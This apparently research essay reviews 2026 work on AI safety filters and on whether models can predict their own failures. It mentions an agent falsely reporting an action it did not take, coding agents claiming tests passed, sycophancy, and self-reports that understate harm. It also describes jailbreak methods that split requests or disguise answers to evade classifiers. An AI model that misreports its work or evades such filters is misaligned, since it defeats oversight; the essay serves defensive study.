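*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs less to start with. People or auditing tools give it a single example of bad behaviour. A model guesses what in the request caused the failure, then writes 20 harmful requests that fit the guess and 20 harmless counterparts. A3 measures how often the target model goes wrong on them, changes the guess a little, and tries again. Ten rounds of five or six guesses each give a rough estimate of how far the fault extends. A3 sets aside the guesses that differ most from the rest as a final test and retrains the target on the others, adjusting the mixture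 of examples over 30 attempts.

The aim was a failure rate below 5% with as few false alarms as possible. On sycophancy, A3 got Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to a failure rate of 5.3% on the final test, with 1.1% false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, using instructions that stated whether each request was unsafe and described a good reply. On a sycophancy benchmark from outside the project, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, still far above 5%, which suggests that A3 missed many forms of sycophancy. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, because A3 had to use ordinary examples for 85% of the training to stop the model from losing its general abilities.

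A3 used pairs of harmful and harmless requests to retrain a model, and a filter needs similar pairs for its training. HaloGuard created its pairs from a list of rules, while A3 found its pairs by probing a particular model for weak spots. Nobody has shown that a filter trained on A3's pairs would work, but it seems an obvious thing to try.

### Changing the filter itself

Several recent systems revise the safeguard around the target model without changing the model. They differ most in where they get feedback about their mistakes.

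*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts wrote for agents that run code or control household robots. Each rule combines simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether an action makes a network call. For example, a rule that blocks every network call it detects will stop harmless scripts that download software, and it may miss a script that steals passwords and reaches the network by an unusual route. AutoSpec finds both kinds of mistake using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then searches for the smallest combination of checks that separates the missed runs from the wrongly blocked ones. In this example, it would add an exception for software installers, then a second rule to block scripts that both read passwords and contact an outside computer. It keeps a change only if the rules then do better on the labelled runs.

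AutoSpec searches with a logic solver, not a language model, and can only combine checks that programmers have already written. So revising a filter doesn't always take much understanding, if someone else provides the labels and the checks.

In the code tests, AutoSpec cut false alarms from 31 to 2 and misses from 1 to 0. In the robot tests, it cut misses from 35 to 3 but added four false alarms. Ma and colleagues present these as results on held-out runs, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe robot runs in their data. In a separate test, they had AutoSpec learn rules from 70% of the tasks and tried those rules on the other 30%. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots. Even these scores are rough, because the whole data set has only 291 runs.

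The finished rules are short enough for a person to read. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could correct each kind of filter, and gave AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 and a language model acting as the classifier 2.7.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which a language model writes the safety filter. EVOLVE receives a user's request and an agent's planned actions. The model identifies the risk and, if it determines that a check is necessary, writes a small Python program for it. The system searches a library for a similar program and merges the two, then runs the result in an isolated environment and audits the code for ten kinds of security flaw. If the program fails, the system makes up to three attempts to repair it before discarding it. This process uses no human labels, and the benchmarks'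 labels are used only to score the final verdicts.

EVOLVE reached F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.92 on three benchmarks of agent safety, using four language models, and beat the four rival systems every time. The growing library seems to have contributed little. Removing the step that merges new programs with old ones lowered F1 on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.89, while making the model choose from a fixed list of risks instead of reasoning freely about each case lowered it to 0.64. Giving the finished library to GPT-4o raised its accuracy from 63% to 78%, but the researchers measured this on the same 252 cases that EVOLVE had used to build the library.

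Before the audit, more than 20% of the programs contained a security flaw on average, and half did in one group, GPT-4o's programs for internet-connected devices. Among the programs that DeepSeek, another language model, wrote for coding tasks, the audit reduced the share with flaws from 45% to 8%. The same underlying model writes and audits the programs, although Yang and colleagues call the audit independent, and a language model also counted the flawed programs. This is close to the circular dependency that O'Shei saw in Claude's self-assessment. The audit also checks for insecure code, so a program could pass it and still block the wrong actions.

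In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and let its safeguard learn only from tasks the agent had already finished. After each task, the system used a record of the agent's actions and the benchmark's official verdict to revise the written material that guided the next one, including safety instructions, permissions and a memory of past cases. In one example, a user asked about power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent guessed that "Sector 1" was the northern part, then reported that it had sent a maintenance crew, although its last check had shown otherwise. SafeCoEvo turned this failed run into a memory entry for later tasks. Halfway through the 1,024 tasks, it also retrained its guard model on the verdicts so far, with a heavier penalty for misses than for false alarms.

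Over the whole sequence, 14% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 28% for the same system without updates. The agent also completed 76% of its tasks instead of 44%, so the safeguard wasn't just blocking more.

Cheng and colleagues then froze the system and gave it 300 new tasks. In 200 of them, an attacker tried to mislead the agent in unfamiliar settings. Unsafe outcomes on these tasks fell from 20% to zero, and task completion rose from 2% to 88%. The other 100 tasks tested general safety, and there the updates raised unsafe outcomes from 17% to 23%. Retraining the guard on all 1,024 tasks brought the figure back to 17%. In this test, SafeCoEvo made the agent much better at resisting one family of attacks but did not make it safer in general.

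Even the successful part relied on the benchmark's evaluation after every task. An agent working in a company gets no such evaluation, and if it caused harm that nobody noticed, a system like this could store the episode as an example of how to do the job.

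## What must a filter's designer know about the system it guards?

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents relied on an outside source, such as a benchmark, an audit or a person's label, to identify the target model's errors. A model that designs a filter for itself may have to find its own faults, and sceptics doubt that it can. Their objection combines three arguments, which are easier to judge separately.

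The argument from coverage goes like this:

1. A filter reliably blocks only the kinds of failure that its rules, training examples or tests cover.
2. Its designer can cover only the failures it knows about.
3. A language model does not know all the ways in which it fails.
4. So a filter that a model designs for itself will leave some of its failures uncovered.

The argument from shared blind spots is about the designer and the target being the same model:

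1. A filter catches a bad answer only if its design treats that answer as bad.
2. Whatever led the model to give a bad answer may also lead it, as designer, to consider the answer acceptable.
3. So the filter will tend to miss the very cases that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of difficult requests, and its filter misses 5% of harmful answers in a general test. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's faults, a harmful answer gets through on 0.05% of those requests, or 1 in 2,000. If the filter misses 60% of this model's harmful answers, the rate is 0.6%, twelve times as high.

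The argument from staleness concerns time:

1. What a designer knows about a model describes one version of it.
2. Developers retrain models, and operators give them new tools and instructions.
3. Each change can introduce failures that the old version didn't have.
4. So a filter that suited the model at its release will suit it less well later.

No policy team knows every way a language model fails, and filters made by people also go out of date. Coverage and staleness therefore count against a self-designed filter only if the model knows less about its failures than the policy team would, or takes longer to discover them. Shared blind spots are a worry more specific to self-designed filters, because people at least make different mistakes from the model.

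### Judging the text, and testing a copy

One reply is that a filter checks what a model writes, not why. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether they came from a jailbreak, a flaw in training or bad luck, so the designer needs to understand chemistry, as with Anthropic's 2025 filter. This also somewhat weakens the staleness argument, since the instructions are just as dangerous when a newer model writes them.

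The reply fails when the text doesn't reveal the harm. A coding agent's report that "all tests passed" reads the same whether or not it ran the tests, so a filter also has to check the record of the agent's actions. The reply also doesn't address blind spots shared by the model and the filter it designs. A model that mistakes a dangerous procedure for a harmless one can make that mistake both when answering a question and when writing the filter's rules.

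Another reply is that a model can study itself from the outside, without introspection, as a person can learn that she talks too fast by listening to a recording. It can send thousands of prompts to a copy of itself, read the answers and count the failures. A3 already works roughly this way on other models.

Testing copies works best for common failures. If a failure happens with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/*p* tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A failure that happens once in a million exchanges would take about three million tries to find with that probability, yet it would happen about a hundred times in a service with a hundred million exchanges. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that no ordinary sample would contain.

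Somebody also has to grade the answers. If another copy of the model grades them, it will pass the answers that the model wrongly considers fine, because both copies share the same blind spot. So this reply covers failures that are fairly common and that the model can recognise when it reads them.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Designing a filter doesn't require every kind of self-understanding. Every filter needs a policy, which is mostly about the world and what people are willing to allow. A model can draft one without knowing anything about its own behaviour, and people can correct the draft.

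The designer also needs to know the range of outputs the target can produce, because the filter must be able to read them. A filter that reads only plain English can't check what the target writes in Swahili or in a cipher, if it can use them. For an agent, the range includes actions, and the operator already has a list of its tools and permissions. The designer can learn much of the rest by sampling the model's answers. The operator can also reduce what the designer needs to know by limiting the agent's access, since an agent with no access to payments needs no filter for them.

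The designer of a filter that reads only inputs must know which inputs trigger failures. An output filter can in principle be designed without this knowledge, though its designers still want such inputs for training and testing. Designers can find these inputs through red-teaming, user reports and automated searches like A3's. None of these methods requires the model to understand itself, but all of them can miss rare triggers, so the coverage argument still mostly holds here.

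A filter that reads text can ignore the internal computation of the model it guards. Some filters use that computation, but they need access to its numbers, not an explanation of them. An explanation would help most with detecting things like lying, which may not be evident from the text alone.

To set a threshold, the designer has to know how often the filter's judge makes mistakes, which means comparing its verdicts with trustworthy labels on new examples. The labels can't all come from the judge, or its errors will look like correct answers. During HaloGuard's development, only human review revealed that a model was rejecting good Amharic translations.

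Finally, the designer needs to know what an update has done. Rerunning the old tests will show whether the filter still handles the old failures, and a fresh search may find new ones. The operator has to notice that something changed, but doesn't have to know why it mattered. A new tool can make a filter inadequate even if the model's weights stay the same.

### What improved Anthropic's filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the 2025 filter, which offers a test of how much each kind of knowledge matters. The researchers first attacked the older design, which used one classifier for questions and another for answers. Some attacks spread a forbidden request across harmless-looking material and had the target model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could recognise the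 danger without seeing the question.

Disguises like these make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

By attacking the system from outside, the designers learned something they had been missing about the range of its possible outputs. They responded by adding an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together while the target is still generating the answer. They didn't train a new classifier for this; the one that had been checking questions also worked on whole exchanges.

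Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks against the older design in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand queries, and 2 against the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, or 0.00885 per thousand.

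That is about half the rate, but two attacks are weak evidence. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old design, there would still have been about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer, assuming the finds were independent. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computing power, and the two filters guarded different Claude models, so the comparison isn't exact. Results from two later versions that also read whole exchanges make the improvement more believable. Across all three classifiers, red-teamers found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, whereas at the old rate they would have found about 19.

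### Reading the model's activations

The later work added a filter that reads the target's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the activations at token *t* are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

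*p*ₜ = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In a toy model with three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, a probe might have weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant *b* of −1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.52, so the probe's estimated probability of harm is just over half. A real probe does the same calculation with many more activations. The best probe in these tests used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

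To fit a probe, researchers run labelled exchanges through the target model and record its activations. Software then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the probe's weights to bring its estimates closer to the labels. Nobody has to know what any activation stands for, and the target model doesn't have to describe its own computation.

Two details of the training made a large difference. The researchers averaged the sums over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set off the filter. They also gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A harmful answer often starts with a harmless introduction, and without this weighting the probe would have learned to flag the introduction too.

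On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It needed almost no extra computation because the target model had already computed the activations.

Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than a pair of separate classifiers. The researchers compared how each filter ranked the same attacks and found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than another text classifier did. This complicates the argument from shared blind spots, because the probe drew on the target's own internals yet added information that the outside classifiers had missed. A filter can apparently be very close to the model it guards without making all the same mistakes, if it uses different evidence.

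The probe still depends on its labels. These came from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, the same model the probe was reading, although labels taken directly from the constitution's training data worked about as well. If the labels mark some kind of harm as acceptable, the probe will probably learn to accept it.

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screened all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combined their scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 work, but their rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073%, which makes the improvement look much smaller. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack.

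Participants in the reward programme for the earlier version, which had no probe, found no single attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A designer that relied on the programme's results would have overestimated the filter's safety.

The staleness argument is also strongest for probes. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and retraining the model can change what those activations represent. The researchers used activations from Sonnet 4 for their experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 for the final system, so they didn't measure how quickly an old probe becomes inaccurate. But refitting a probe takes little compute, provided somebody has labelled examples and access to the new model's activations.

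### Filters that predict consequences

An agent's filter may need to stop an action that looks harmless but leads to harm several steps later, so it needs some way to predict the action's consequences. A text filter can block a harmful sentence once it appears.

ReGuard, the filter in *From Refusal to Recovery* that corrects unsafe actions, learns to do this from a simulator. Its designers define a safety margin for every situation. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart, so a negative number means overspending. The filter then estimates

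*V* = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin that will ever occur.

If *V* is negative, even the best behaviour ends in failure. ReGuard therefore allows an action only if it estimates that a safe course will still exist afterwards, and otherwise substitutes its own. In one test, the budget was $50 and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item is harmless in itself, but it may use up a removal that the agent needs for an expensive one.

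In a driving simulation where each filter steered the car, ReGuard reached the goal safely on 77.3% of trips. GPT-5, with no special training and minimal reasoning, did so on 39.5%. A version of the filter with direct access to the car's true position succeeded on 85.2%. ReGuard's main weakness was that it overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions it could not recover from.

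The same copy of ReGuard also protected three driving agents of different sizes without access to their weights. It needed a lot of information about the road but very little about the agents, because it could take over whenever an agent proposed something dangerous. This is good evidence that a filter can work without an understanding of the system it guards, although few real workplaces have a simulator good enough to train it.

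Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. In the main experiments, the same model chose the actions and made the predictions, which comes close to a model filtering itself. In some runs, the agent could consult the predictions but was free to ignore them. In others, a gate checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted consequences were bad.

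On office-style computer tasks, the gate raised safety scores for all four models tested. GLM-5.3-Flash's score, for example, rose from 64 to 75 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 86 to 77. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one of the four models. Optional advice was less useful than the gate, and it lowered two models' safety scores on the computer tasks. On those tasks, an agent with the gate also used about six times as many tokens as an agent without predictions.

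Oddly, when the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, safety on the computer tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90 and completion dropped to 14. So at least part of the gate's benefit came from interrupting the agent rather than from foresight, since an agent that gets very little done has few chances to do harm.

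Zhao and colleagues also tried running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment to see its actual effect. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 when they used ordinary predictions. Knowing the immediate effect of an action wasn't enough, because the agent could still go wrong later.

To look further ahead, the predictor had to anticipate the agent's later choices as well as their effects, and several models missed many more of the risky steps. Unlike ReGuard, this kind of filter needs a model of the agent. If the agent and the predictor are the same model, the filter's quality depends partly on how well that model can predict itself.

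### Does every good regulator need a model?

A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to settle the matter in the sceptics' favour. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control an outcome, such as a thermostat. If a safety filter is a regulator, the title suggests that it must contain a model of the AI system it guards.

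The theorem is about three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's action, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which the authors measure by entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcome becomes less certain. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, so its action is a function of that state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

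To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Always choosing the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so a regulator that mixes A and B can't be optimal. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but that randomness achieves nothing, so the simplest regulator always takes the same action in that state.

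This result is much weaker than the title suggests. "Model" here means only that the regulator's action depends on the system's state in a fixed way. As *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify. For example, a safety filter that blocks everything always shows the user the same refusal, so the entropy is zero and the filter counts as both a good regulator and a model of the system. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would also qualify.

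Even with this definition, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A filter usually doesn't, because it receives a user's question but not what the user plans to do with the answer.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He also shows that an optimal regulator does need an internal model when it receives information in stages, stores as little as possible, and faces later decisions varied enough that any difference in what it has learned about the system could matter. It must then store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the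 system's possible states. A filter with limited memory that follows an agent through a long task is somewhat like this regulator, but a filter that checks one answer for nerve-agent chemistry isn't.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader theorem that uses a different meaning of "model". Whenever a regulator succeeds, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change as new information arrives. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the 1970 theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

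Conant and Ashby also remark that if a system's behaviour changes over time, the best regulator has to change with it, which gives a little more support to the sceptics' argument about staleness. But the theorem concerns the regulator, not its designer. They allow that a model might develop as people improve the regulator, without anyone building it deliberately. A linear probe develops in much the same way, when software adjusts its weights to fit the labels.

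## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

To list its own failure modes, a model would have to predict how it would behave in conversations it hasn't had yet. Refusals are a natural test of this, since a filter has to catch the requests that the model should refuse but doesn't. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tests whether Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can predict their own refusals.

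The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each came in its original wording and two paraphrases. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, with no record of the prediction, and Gondil compared its answer with what it had predicted.

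Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that refuses almost nothing would score well by always predicting that it will answer. Gondil therefore also measured sensitivity. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted. A false alarm, in this study, is a predicted refusal that didn't happen, not a harmless item that a filter blocks. Sensitivity is then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

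where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. With 95% hits and 5% false alarms, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so *d*′ is about 3.3. A model that guesses at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and its *d*′ is zero.

The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 predicted 95.7% of its responses correctly, Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 80.0%. Llama's trouble was that it predicted refusal far too often. It was right about 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused, but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered. (Gondil gives Llama a *d*′ of 3.29, but these two rates work out to about 2.8, so the published figure may be too generous.)

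### Requests that a model refuses only sometimes

Accuracy was much lower, between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model refused inconsistently. Each of these requests had three wordings, of which the model usually refused one or two. Always guessing the more common outcome for each request would be right two thirds of the time, so GPT-5.2's 66% and 69% show almost no ability to predict which wordings it would refuse. The Claude models did a little better, at 75% to 79%.

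Some prediction errors don't reflect poor self-knowledge, because no predictor can do well when the decision is close to a coin flip, as Gondil also points out. The paper also claims that real ambiguity is rare, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But three tries per request can only give a rate of zero, a third, two thirds or one, so that band was bound to be nearly empty.

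A filter's designer most needs good predictions about harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The filter is most useful for these requests because an attacker can keep asking. If the model refuses two times in three, and each try is independent, an attacker who asks three times will get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A filter adds little where the model always refuses, and it should not block harmless answers.

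Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and failed to predict only 3 that did. A model with this bias would leave gaps in a filter it designed, because it would omit rules against requests it wrongly expected to refuse. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a slight bias towards predicting too few refusals.

Confidence scores could help, if they are reliable. Gondil measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sonnet 4.5's average gap between the two was only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions and got 98.3% of those right. From the overall figures, it must have got about 80% of the others right. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore produce a useful list of requests it was unsure about, and people could write rules for those. The same method would fail with Llama, whose gap was 0.216 and whose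 most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 made four fifths of its errors at full confidence.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, their prediction accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%. Gondil tested plain requests, not jailbreaks, so a model that predicts its normal refusals well might still be wrong about the prompts an attacker would send.

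### Self-knowledge or knowledge of chatbots?

Anyone who has used a few chatbots could predict many of these refusals without knowing anything specific to Claude. Gondil didn't ask the models to predict one another, so the study can't separate self-knowledge from a general idea of what AI assistants refuse.

A model has an advantage in designing its own filter only if it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence can't use. If a different model can predict the first model's failures just as well, the operator can have that model design the filter instead and avoid some of the blind spots that the first model would share with its own filter.

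In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted what the first model would do on new tasks. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it seems to be using information that the examples don't contain.

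The questions were about simple properties of the answer a model would give. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should respond "u" when asked for the second letter of its answer. The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

After training on about 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, which levelled off at about 35% with more data. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%.

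Running the test in both directions rules out the explanation that one model is better at the task, but not every other difference between the models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences in training data or in what a model learns easily can look like introspection. For example, Llama's habits might just be easier for Llama to learn.

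In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions partly kept up with the change, but were still wrong about two thirds of the time.

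Binder and colleagues suspect that the model runs a small simulation, working out its next word internally and then reading off the second letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it shows a model monitoring its internal states. Besides the logical limits on complete self-prediction, such a simulation would have little room for long answers. Binder and colleagues found that models did no better than simple guessing when predicting the length of their own replies, the main character in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable.

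The result most relevant to filters was also negative. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would drop its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. A filter designer needs to know when a model will give in to pressure, so the model's advantage in predicting the second letter of its own output is not much help.

Other tests of privileged access disagree. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage when models predict whether their own answers are correct, even between two large models with the same number of layers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that the ability doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another. An advantage that appears only on some tasks would be hard to rely on for a general list of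 a model's own failures.

### Forecasts about AI in general

A list of failure modes must cover how often a model gives in, lies or misuses a tool, and in which situations, which requires broader predictions than those about single prompts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions with nine behavioural evaluations, including ones for sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and agents breaking company policy. They used nine models from six laboratories and ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without extended reasoning.

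Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user pushes back. The researchers asked for a predicted rate in every condition and compared the predictions with what the model had done. They varied both the information and the subject of the question, as in these average scores:

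| What the predictor had | Whom it was asked about | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | That model, by an outside analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | +0.28 |

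These scores are correlations, not accuracies. The +0.28 in the last row is the average correlation between predicted and measured rates when models saw the exact test questions and forecast the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted rates rose and fell perfectly in line with the measured ones, and 0 would mean no such relation. So the forecasts gave a modest indication of which conditions were riskier, but every predicted rate could still have been far too low.

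The difference between +0.28 and the +0.24 for self-prediction is small enough to be chance, but it is no evidence that asking a model about itself helps. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. The outside analyst in the table was Claude Sonnet 4, which made better predictions from a model's record than the model itself did.

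The study did not detect that frontier models were better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a margin of error wide enough to hide a moderate gain or loss. Where frontier models did improve, they also got better at predicting other models.

A lack of differences between models could explain their poor self-predictions on some tests, such as the one for ability in different subjects, where all the models tend to find the same things hard. But on the tests of agents that break policy, as much as 97% of the reliably measurable variation was particular to each model. A designer working from a general theory of AI assistants would probably write sensible rules for the common faults and miss the unusual ones.

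Asking models about themselves did clearly make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models given a description of the evaluation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact test questions, the gap was 9 points. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is a little less reliable than the others. Still, it is consistent with their planned analysis, which found that self-reports understated the behaviour. On PropensityBench, a test of misuse under pressure, the predictions were 42 points too low.

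A model asked to list its own faults will therefore tend to leave some out or call them rare. It would be better to show it examples of the actual tasks to be filtered, ask it to list the faults of capable AI agents in general, and then test which of those faults it has.

Testing a model on invented scenarios can also be unreliable. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from descriptions of the evaluations, then ran the target model on them. Its behaviour in these scenarios correlated with its behaviour on the real evaluation at only +0.14, a weaker correlation than the better forecasts achieved. The exception was a test of whether agents turn against their operators, where the correlation was +0.56. A designer that tests a copy of itself will learn how it behaves in the scenarios it invents, but may learn little about how it behaves in the ones users bring.

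Training didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved on closely related questions, but the training also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up describing fairly well how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder's single-word results don't carry over because a model computes the second letter of an answer while producing it, but never computes how often it gives in across a thousand conversations.

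### Learning from experiments on the prompt

It may be easier for a model to explain a fault it has already shown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used an AI agent to look for strange behaviour in responses to real user prompts and find its cause by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program that picks a random number. For the settings 10 and 2, it gave the range of possible values as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 tries. The settings were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 tries.

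Experiments like this provide training questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the settings would change the description. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on nearly 37,000 of them. They then tested it on a task the training hadn't targeted. The model saw posts about personal disputes in which the user had added an opinion, and had to predict whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen answered yes every time, so it got half the cases right. After training, it got about 87% right.

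A model can thus learn a good deal about what triggers its own behaviour, but a different model can learn it just as well from the same training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of one model's behaviour, compared their predictions, and then repeated the test for the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on either model's behaviour, did about as well or slightly better just by reading the conversation.

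Two models of this size can't settle what a frontier model knows about itself. Karvonen and colleagues also report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find privileged access with the same two models, in the narrower task of predicting the effect of a planted hint. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before any private knowledge can show, which would take more data when the behaviour is more varied.

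For someone building a filter, the experiments are the useful part. Once an agent has found that a certain phrase triggers a fault, any competent model can use the finding to write a rule or more test cases, so the operator can leave the target model out of the job.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner test of self-knowledge because researchers can give a model a habit and know what it should report. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* quotes an example in which a model trained to write code with security holes might say, "The code I write is insecure".

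In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced three of the settings with open models. A model that had learned to prefer risky bets over safe ones described itself as risk-seeking in every answer. One that had learned to write insecure code reported this in 85% of answers. In the hardest setting, the model had learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word. Its answers pointed to the word 66% of the time when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

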